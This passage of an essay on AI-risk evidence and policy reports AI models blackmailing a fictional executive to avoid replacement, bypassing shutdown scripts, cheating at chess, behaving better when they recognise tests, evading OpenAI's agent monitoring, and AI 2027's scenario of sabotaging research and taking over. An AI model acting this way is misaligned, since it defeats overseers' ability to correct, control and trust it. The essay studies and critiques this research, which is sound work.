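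Closer access has revealed problems that tests on a finished model would miss. One researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. They reported in October that agents could avoid the monitoring in several ways, and that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models.

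METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how such access can limit what evaluators publish. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which bears directly on Good's old idea of machines designing better machines. Newsroom America reports the estimate as a possible doubling of the pace of progress. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it.

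METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. A minister who reads the assessment therefore gets a conclusion, some of the reasons for it, and a description of what was left out. The minister has to trust METR about the undisclosed reasons, much as Ursula von der Leyen trusted the signatories of the extinction statement, although METR's staff have at least seen the evidence.

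## Can test results carry the case without the older arguments?

A high score on a capability evaluation shows that a model can do something dangerous. A catastrophe would require several more steps, and evaluators can test some of them much better than others.

### From a score to a catastrophe

For an AI system to cause a catastrophe of its own accord, it must be able to do the harmful thing, tend to do it, have the opportunity, and get past the safeguards. The chance of all four is a product:

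P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(T) × P(O) × P(S)

- P(A) is the chance that the system is able to do the harm.
- P(T) is the chance that an able system tends to do it.
- P(O) is the chance that such a system gets the opportunity.
- P(S) is the chance that it then gets past the safeguards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that these probabilities are 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.005, or 0.5%. If a test then proves that the system has the ability, P(A) becomes 1 and the risk doubles to 1%. A sceptic who accepts the test but puts P(T) at 0.001 gets 0.01%, a hundredth of that estimate.

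| Step | What tests can show | What still needs an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | whether today's model can complete the tasks | what later models will be able to do |
| Tendency | how often it misbehaves in staged scenarios | whether it would do the same in real use, and why |
| Opportunity | very little, though inspectors can check what access a model has now | how much access people will give to later models |
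| Safeguards | whether present safeguards catch present models | whether any safeguard would hold against a far more capable system |

Tests for hacking or weapons skills need little philosophical argument behind them, because the person misusing the model supplies the intent, but the case for loss of control needs much more.

Swoboda and colleagues divide the older case into five stages: badly specified goals, useful intermediate goals such as staying switched on, rapid self-improvement, resistance to correction, and a machine too clever for anyone to regain control of it. Experiments now bear on the first four. Models exploit flaws in their scoring, some bypass shutdown scripts, and METR has estimated how much AI speeds up AI research. Nobody can test the fifth stage because no superintelligence exists, so people still have to rely on arguments like Vinge's about the prisoner and his slow-witted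 jailers.

### The blackmail experiments

In June 2025, Anthropic published the most famous attempt to measure how models tend to behave. Its researchers had language models handle email at a fictional company. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down and replace it that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Nobody told it to connect the two facts. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of trials, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%. The blackmail stopped when the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's.

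Anthropic had reported similar behaviour a month earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4, and the BBC reported in its headline that the system resorted to blackmail if told it would be removed. The headline was accurate, but anyone who read only that would not have learned that the company, the executive and the affair were all invented. Official readers of this kind of research were sometimes more careful. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) told the state's governor that evidence of strategic deception by AI models had increased. They called the effects currently benign but thought they might foreshadow future harm.

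The obvious objection is that Anthropic wrote a scenario in which blackmail was the natural next step. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that Anthropic concedes much of this in its supplementary material. The scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They conclude that we can learn little from the experiment about how often a model would resort to blackmail in a less contrived situation.

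Anthropic replied that it had deliberately limited the model's options to find a failure before it happened in real use, and that it knew of no real case. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but the percentage still doesn't show how often the failure would happen in real use. Car makers' crash tests are also contrived, but people accept them because engineers know roughly how often cars hit things at that speed. Nobody knows how often an AI model at work will be about to be replaced by someone who is having an affair and whose email it can read.

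One of Anthropic's results makes the rate even harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the trials where its reasoning stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where its reasoning stated that it was a test. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction. It also suggests that a model might behave better in tests than in real use.

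The experiment can't show why the models resorted to blackmail. One explanation is instrumental convergence, since a model that is switched off cannot finish its job. Another is imitation. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many blackmailers, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that models could pick up such schemes from it. If instrumental convergence is the cause, the behaviour should appear with many different goals and grow more effective as models improve. If the models are imitating what they have read, the behaviour should depend heavily on how much the scene resembles a thriller, and different training might remove it. The 96% figure fits both explanations, but an official deciding how worried to be about the next model needs to know which is closer to the truth.

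### The chimpanzee comparison

Summerfield and his eleven co-authors work at Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the bodies governments set up to test AI. Their critique compared research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its makers would not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers and reporters were thrilled. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. He recorded every session and counted the signs. He found that the trainers were prompting the signs without realising it, and that Nim mostly strung together signs for things he wanted until someone gave them to him. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs asking for an orange. After Terrace published his findings,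 funders withdrew from the whole field.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in studies of scheming. The first is reliance on anecdotes. Many people know that GPT-4 lied to a TaskRabbit worker about having poor eyesight, but fewer know that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. Some studies also lack a proper comparison. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which the critics accept as cheating. But the experimenters defined hacks to include unexpected moves, which a model may make because it is bad at chess.

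Summerfield and colleagues also make a more fundamental complaint about theory. They argue that many shutdown experiments simply give a model two conflicting instructions and a menacing cover story. A model would face the same kind of conflict if a researcher told it to recommend one dessert but also let it know that another was better, and nobody would call its wavering an existential risk. Summerfield and colleagues also object to describing models as "willing" or "pretending", since an actor who plays a gangster convincingly reveals nothing about how he behaves at home.

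The dessert comparison proves less than it seems to, because an instruction to stop is a safeguard, unlike a recommendation for pudding. A model that weighs "stop" against other instructions is a problem for the people relying on it, whatever its motives. The later shutdown study by Schlatter and colleagues also met the demand for numbers, though its results partly support the critics, because clearer instructions removed most of the resistance.

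Summerfield and colleagues admit that the analogy fails in one respect, because chimpanzees were not getting better at language every few months. They grant that there are good theoretical reasons to think AI systems could scheme, and say they want stricter experiments because they take the danger seriously. But they do not accept that a grave danger justifies a looser standard of proof, and they warn that work that isn't credible damages the whole field.

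After years of complaints that AI risk was all theory and no data, twelve government scientists were now objecting that the data had too little theory behind it. An experimenter who wants to test for scheming has to state in advance what would cause it, when it should appear and what else could explain the same behaviour. The arguments about goals and means are one of the few places to find such predictions.

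### How much evidence should a government demand?

The demand for evidence had its biggest political success in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause critical harm and adopt safeguards, supervised by a new state board.

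In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by cost and computing power, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. He wrote that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Yet he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A government that acts before a catastrophe has to rely on other evidence, chiefly from tests, which the bill would have required.

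Wiener called the suggestion that his bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". His office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, supports this mainly by saying that leading AI minds had helped to craft the bill. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton and cites a survey of researchers' worries, but describes no test result. Like the politicians who had quoted the extinction statement a year earlier, Wiener answered a question about evidence mostly by citing prominent people.

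Both men had to choose between acting early on thin evidence and waiting until it was too late, which the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma." Sudden jumps in AI's abilities make waiting riskier, and more research does not remove the dilemma when AI improves faster than researchers can study it.

Newsom had asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead an expert report on what the state should do. The report came out in June 2025 and did not back or oppose any particular bill. But Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote it, rejected the narrowest reading of the governor's words. They argue that evidence includes simulations, historical comparisons and scientific reasoning as well as harm that has already happened. Their example is that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

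The example is right about nuclear weapons, but it makes the theory of AI risk look better supported than it is. Theory can count as evidence, though some theories have proved much more trustworthy than others. Physicists could predict the explosion because they had measured how atoms split and had equations that worked. Philosophers still dispute the premises about goals behind the claim that a superintelligence would probably turn against people.

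Bommasani and colleagues had better evidence of what models could do, and they listed what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic had added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues recommended rules that would produce more evidence, including company disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and reporting of harmful incidents.

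Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, had made a more combative case for the same kind of rules that February. They argue that a government that insists on strong evidence before it regulates may never get it, because companies hold most of the evidence and have reasons not to share it. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They say that poor understanding can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

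They list fifteen measures of the second kind, such as registering large models and reporting incidents. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine in February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

Casper and colleagues also accuse some of those who call for evidence of trying to delay action. They compare a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047 with a cancer doctor's 1965 statement to Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". A prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, and Casper and colleagues found that five of them had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Li, Rishi Bommasani, Daniel Ho, Percy Liang and Dawn Song, all among the seventeen, later worked on the California report, which recommended much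 the same process rules as Casper and colleagues did.

The history of tobacco shows that people can use a demand for proof to stall, but not that Newsom was stalling. A year to the day after the veto, he signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. That fits the distinction between labels and bans quite well. But SB 53 also set its threshold partly by computing power, which he had criticised in SB 1047, so his stated objections cannot all have been decisive. Casper and colleagues compare people who want more proof to the tobacco industry, but AlgorithmWatch's Nicolas Kayser-Bril has made the same comparison with people who warn of extinction.

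A high standard of evidence hurts claims about present harms as well as warnings about the future. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at Stanford, as saying there was no massive evidence of discrimination by AI. They add that subtle bias is harder to measure than open bias, so a government that acts only on what laboratories can measure will overlook some present harms.

### Can anyone put a number on doom?

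Some people fill the gaps that tests leave with estimates of the probability of AGI risk. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these numbers. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, as Casper and colleagues quote it, they call estimating this probability "not meaningful" because there are no past data to check the predictions against.

A forecaster can usually justify a probability by counting past cases, as an insurer does with car crashes, or by calculating from a theory, as an astronomer does when predicting an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. No AI has ever wiped out a species, so forecasters of AI extinction risk have no past cases to count, and they have no accepted theory to calculate from. In an essay the same year, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of this risk are therefore personal judgement dressed up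 as numbers.

A forecaster's good record on other questions gives only limited support to their estimate of the risk of disaster. If a hundred comparable technologies each had a 1% chance of ending in disaster, there would be about a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none did, so a forecaster who had said 0.1% could easily look right. There are not a hundred comparable technologies, and the 2023 project that brought worried people and sceptics together ended with medians of 20% and 0.12% respectively.

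In *Big bang, low bar*, his October 2023 reply to *Nature*, the philosopher Huw Price argued that the graver the danger, the lower the bar for taking it seriously. Emergency doctors send many healthy people for heart tests because missing a heart attack is so dangerous. Criminal courts set a high bar instead, and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concluded that the burden of proof in the AI debate falls on those who want to dismiss the risk.

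Price takes his benchmark from airlines, which have about one serious accident per ten million flights. He suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the species. The sceptics' median estimate of 0.12% is 12,000 times higher. The comparison is shaky because one figure is per flight and the other covers most of a century, but no sensible adjustment would bring 0.12% down to a level Price thinks people could ignore.

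His other example supports both sides. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000. Engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the real figure at about one in 100. Price concludes that managers should listen to engineers who bring bad news. But the example also gives Narayanan and Kapoor good reason to distrust risk estimates for a machine that nobody has built, since people at one agency differed a thousandfold over a vehicle that had already flown nine times.

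Price's principle also has to account for the cost of the response. Otherwise, anyone could justify any policy by imagining a large enough catastrophe. Suppose a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage and a rule would certainly prevent it. If the rule costs $100 million, it is worth having when the chance of disaster is above 0.01%. If it costs $100 billion, the chance has to be above 10%. Nearly everyone's estimate in the 2023 project would have justified the $100 million rule, but the sceptics' estimates would have been far too low to justify the $100 billion one.

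The two sides are therefore closer than they sound. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones, and the Obama administration had reasoned the same way in 2016. Process rules that impose little burden meet this standard. A worldwide halt to AI development does not, so its advocates have to defend a high estimate of the risk, which at present means defending the philosophical case.

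### Models that recognise the test

In a test of its tendencies, a model can behave well because something about the situation suggests it is being tested. Tests of ability mostly avoid this problem, since a model cannot fake a skill it doesn't have.

The effect on the evidence is easy to calculate. Say an evaluator starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is dangerous. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. After a pass, the suspicion should fall to

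(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3%. Now suppose the dangerous model can recognise the test and so passes 95% of the time as well. The suspicion stays at 10%, and the evaluator has learned nothing.

Researchers have found that models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use far better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues think it is an exaggeration to say that such a model "knows" it is being tested. They note that a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes does not know whether its own computer is indoors. That is a fair point about language, but the calculation above does not require self-knowledge, because a pass loses its value if the model merely responds differently to test-like material.

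By 2026 this had become a practical dispute. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared in a set of cybersecurity tests, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree over whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models being more aware that they were being evaluated. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right. Models can also mistake a real setting for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes models that broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation.

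### What a company's risk rating rests on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the company's own account of how a model's abilities could lead to catastrophe. It divides the argument about misaligned models into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned in all its behaviour without the company knowing.

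Anthropic gives four grounds for that second claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Separately, two of these support only "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they are reasonably independent, and they may not be. If models can behave well because they recognise a test, the company's good experience with earlier models could be misleading for the same reason as its tests of the current ones. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. It also rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such a hidden fault exists.

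Anthropic raised its overall rating for this danger from "very low" in its previous report to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists. METR staff reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

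METR's review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. Material missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, so even a careful reader of the published evidence would have been somewhat too reassured.

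If limited ability is the main reason to think the risk is low, judging the risk depends heavily on measuring ability well, which is getting harder. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the best time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. But Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do nearly everything in the test. A range that wide is not much use for setting a threshold.

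METR has since extended the scale with harder tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. As Newsroom America notes, success at tasks such as choosing a new research direction is hard to define and slow to confirm. Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and said much more work was needed. A system trying to escape human control would also need the kind of judgement used in choosing a research direction, so a low score on tasks that require it is somewhat reassuring, provided the tests are good enough to detect improvement.

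The same difficulty affects Anthropic's assessment of how far AI could automate research, the modern form of Good's intelligence explosion. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the resulting risk was very low. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of this capability had also reached their ceiling. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

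## How did scenarios and books about superintelligence find readers in government in 2025?

In 2025, the British and American governments were dropping the word "safety". The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, played down AI safety in Paris, but three months later he said he had read a story in which AI kills almost everyone.

### Paris and Munich

Vance spoke on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. According to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*, he told other leaders that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about AI opportunity, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He thought power plants and factories would win it. He also repeated a charge that free-market critics had been making since 2023, advising leaders to ask whether the safety rules that a dominant company requests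 would help the public or the company (lmmx, 2025, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*). More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the Associated Press (2025) reported that the United States did not.

*Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, a sympathetic column (Hodges, 2025), quotes Vance as saying that his position did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". He promised to keep American AI and chips away from hostile governments. He also compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which he had held the day before, as dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. The comparison covers misuse but not loss of control, because a sword does nothing unless somebody swings it. The American testing institute, which also lost "safety" from its name, survived with a similar focus on misuse.

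Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's priorities and announced a new team on criminal misuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. In 2023, however, Britain had described the institute's remit more broadly, from bias and misinformation to loss of human control.

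The press release did not mention loss of control, but in a statement ten days later, reproduced in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle cited Yoshua Bengio's international report and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves". He said Britain must not ignore them, and that the institute would test models from any country, open or closed. Kyle had dropped bias, a harm people could already document, and kept the danger that critics called speculative. Party politics explains this better than evidence does, because Vance had just complained in Paris about ideological bias and censorship, which gave a British minister reason to avoid both subjects. Kyle did not say this was his reason.

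The renaming also had critics on the other side. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. AI Now saw the British government turning towards military uses of AI, which carry their own security risks.

### A story with dates in it

In April 2025 a small American non-profit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI.

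The story follows an invented company, OpenBrain, which trains AI agents to do AI research. By early 2026 its work on algorithms goes 1.5 times as fast as it would without them. A year later it goes three times as fast, and China steals a copy of the model. By the end of 2027 OpenBrain's AI is better than the best people at every intellectual task. It has also acquired goals of its own and seems to be sabotaging the research meant to correct them. An employee leaks the warning signs to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind.

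*AI 2027* has two endings. If the committee votes to race, each generation of AI passes its own goals to the next. Robots build factories that build more robots, and the American and Chinese systems secretly strike a deal under cover of a peace agreement. In 2030 they release a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and builds an AI that does what people intend, though a handful of people may control it.

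This is Good's intelligence explosion with dates added, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors also respond to the objection that gains would shrink. Suppose ordinary research halves the cost of training a given model every year and would run out of improvements after five to ten years. If AI makes research 100 times faster, the cost halves every 3.65 days. The improvements run out after 18 to 37 days, but by then the cost has fallen by a factor of between 32 and about 1,000. The example assumes that AI could make research 100 times faster, which is uncertain because experiments also take computing power and time.

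The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, described the process in *50* (Filan, 2026), an interview for a podcast on AI safety. The estimates of computing power went almost directly into the plot. The forecasts of when AI would automate research, and how fast it would then improve, mostly came later and explained a story that already existed. Moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. Readers who took the plot for the output of a mathematical model overestimated how much it depended on one.

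A detailed story is also less likely to come true than a vague one. If a plot depends on ten independent details, each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Lifland thought the particular goals the story gives its AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being correct. But a writer can't produce a realistic story by choosing the most likely event each month. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, the most likely outcome each month is that nothing extraordinary happens, but the chance of at least one surprise over two years is 52%. Lifland thought the team had, if anything, included too few surprises.

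He put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, since keeping people alive might take very few of its resources. So one of the story's writers thought its most famous event would probably not happen, even if AI escaped control.

### The vice-president's answer

In a May 2025 interview, Vance told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, that he worried about a world without cybersecurity, in which a safe bank account was "a relic of the past". He added that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", referring to Douthat's earlier guest, Kokotajlo. thezvi's newsletter *AI #117* reproduces the exchange, and Axios' *First look* (2026) also reports that Vance read *AI 2027*.

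Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "I don't know", Vance said, because China might carry on and Americans might be "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. David Chalmers had heard similar reasoning from his audience at West Point fifteen years earlier. Vance, however, left the question open in public, three months after telling Europe to stop worrying about safety. He also hoped that Pope Leo would provide the moral leadership on AI that he thought Washington could not.

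Lifland says the story reached so many readers because a scenario feels more pressing than an abstract argument and is easier to read to the end. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several of the team's drafts to make them more engaging. In 2023, the political scientist Daniel Drezner had offered a more general explanation in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*. He argued that people judge a new danger by the examples that come to mind, and that history offers so few cases of technology threatening to end the world that both experts and the public turn to films and novels.

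The plot of *AI 2027* also gave officials a role. It has secrets to protect, a whistleblower, a rival power and a vote, whereas Nick Bostrom's scenario of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator has no part for a vice-president. Vance's reply to Douthat addressed the same dilemma that the committee faces in *AI 2027*. The mechanism was also easy to grasp for anyone who had watched AI write software in 2025. On the Lawfare Podcast, which has an audience of lawyers and national security specialists, Frazier had Lifland explain it as a program that codes as well as the best human but faster and more cheaply.

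None of this proves that the storytelling attracted readers in government. Kokotajlo was a former insider whose earlier predictions had held up well, and he had appeared on a New York Times podcast that Vance evidently knew about. AI was also better at coding than it had been when Bostrom wrote his book. And there was no sign that reading the story changed what Vance did. The Trump administration turned towards testing a year later, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials.

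### The cost of putting a year in the title

By the time the story came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028. Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, explained that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely single year, and because "it would be annoying to change".

The most likely year and the median can differ substantially. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027 itself, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance passes 50%. Few readers make this distinction, and a title has no room to explain it. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website saying that its medians had been "somewhat longer" than 2027.

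Some people in Washington felt misled when Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AGI to around 2030. Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had testified beside Sam Altman in 2023, reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". Marcus had called AI 2027 a work of fiction when it came out. He now argued that American policy rested on it, and that such stories were free marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which need investors to believe that AGI is near.

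*AI 2027* came out in April, two months after Vance's speech about power plants and American dominance, so at most it reinforced a race that the administration had already chosen. It is too early to call the forecast wrong, since 2027 has not begun. Lifland accepted several technical criticisms of the timeline model, including some from a blogger called titotal, and pushed his own forecasts back by one to three years. But in the interview, recorded early in 2026, he said that recent progress might lead him to move them earlier again.

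Krishnan's reaction still shows that a warning with a specific date can lose an official's trust as soon as its author revises the date, even when revising it is the honest thing to do. Vague warnings avoid this risk because they have no date to revise. In the sequel, published in July 2026, the date is part of a policy proposal. According to Axios, the sequel proposes an international deal, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo said it was good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

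### A title that meant what it said

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die, and said they were not exaggerating. Yudkowsky had made the same claim in TIME two years earlier, and it drew laughter in the White House press room.

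The book became a New York Times bestseller, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommended it. Stephen Marche gave it a scathing review in the New York Times, likening reading it to being stuck in a room with annoying students trying mushrooms.

People began arguing about the book's title months before publication. Some assumed that it was hyperbole, or that "everyone dies" must refer to jobs. Another critic asked whether Yudkowsky really put the probability at 100%. He replied that titles are short and almost never include probabilities. That is a fair point, but most people will read only the title, and an official who repeats it makes a much stronger claim than "the risk is too high to accept". The weaker claim would be enough to justify the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

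The book's argument still depends on the premises about goals that philosophers dispute, and no test result from 2025 could show that *everyone* would die. Its success is therefore evidence that the test-based case had not simply replaced the philosophical one. Many people were willing to read the most extreme version of the old argument, though many of them had presumably used chatbots that made it easier to take seriously.

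### Bannon, Beck and the Duchess of Sussex

On 22 October the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter of 2023, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

More than 800 people had signed the call for a ban on superintelligence by the day of its release, according to The AI Track's *Leading AI, Business, and Media Figures Call for Superintelligence Ban*. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, several researchers based in China, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck beside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former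 chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 extinction statement, which asked for the risk to be made a global priority and required nothing of them. They did not sign this one, which called for a prohibition that would have stopped work they were doing.

The list helped to answer the common complaint that the people giving the warnings shared a narrow ideology or were trying to promote a start-up. Those charges were hard to make against a group that included Bannon, Rice and a retired admiral.

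The text also helped by offering several reasons to sign. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon join forces against superintelligence development* quotes its list of worries, which runs from "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" through lost freedoms and national security to "even potential human extinction". Someone worried only about jobs could sign it. The range of signatories is therefore good evidence that superintelligence worried people across American politics, but much weaker evidence that they all expected the same disaster.

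Newspapers treated the call for a ban on superintelligence as they had treated Stephen Hawking's article in 2014. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press report, ran in Fortune under a headline that named four celebrities and no current AI researcher, and said they wanted a ban before superintelligence "destroys the world". The headline presented the last and most tentative risk on the call's list as the whole reason for the ban.

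An official who wanted to act on the statement would have had trouble with its conditions. It does not define a broad consensus or say who would measure public support. (Transformer also cites a poll in which 30% of Americans thought superhuman AI should never be developed, which suggests that the second condition would take some meeting.)

### Extinction, by appointment

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, ran the closest thing to an experiment in blunt language in Westminster. In the autumn of 2024, it began asking British politicians for meetings. Its staff told them plainly that AI might cause human extinction, then asked them to sign a public statement.

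ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that staff gave 126 of the first 140 briefings to parliamentarians and 14 to aides alone. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and politicians from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. ControlAI wanted signatures to be public so that politicians who were privately worried would learn that others were too.

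By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed and ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some politicians signed by email or before their meeting began, so the ratio of signatures to meetings, 78%, overstates how well the meetings worked. Among those who did not already support the campaign when their meeting began, about 48.5% signed. At that rate, 160 meetings would account for about 78 of the signatures. Roughly three people did this work, starting with no contacts in Parliament.

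The record is impressive for a small group, but the 48.5% doesn't measure what blunt language achieves, because ControlAI wrote to politicians it didn't know and they decided whether to meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it writes to 1,000 politicians, 200 of whom would back almost any regulation of AI. If 60% of those 200 agree to meet, and 5% of the other 800 do, the group holds 160 meetings, 120 of them with politicians who were already prepared to sign. It could then get a sign-up rate of 48.5%, or a much higher one, without changing anybody's mind.

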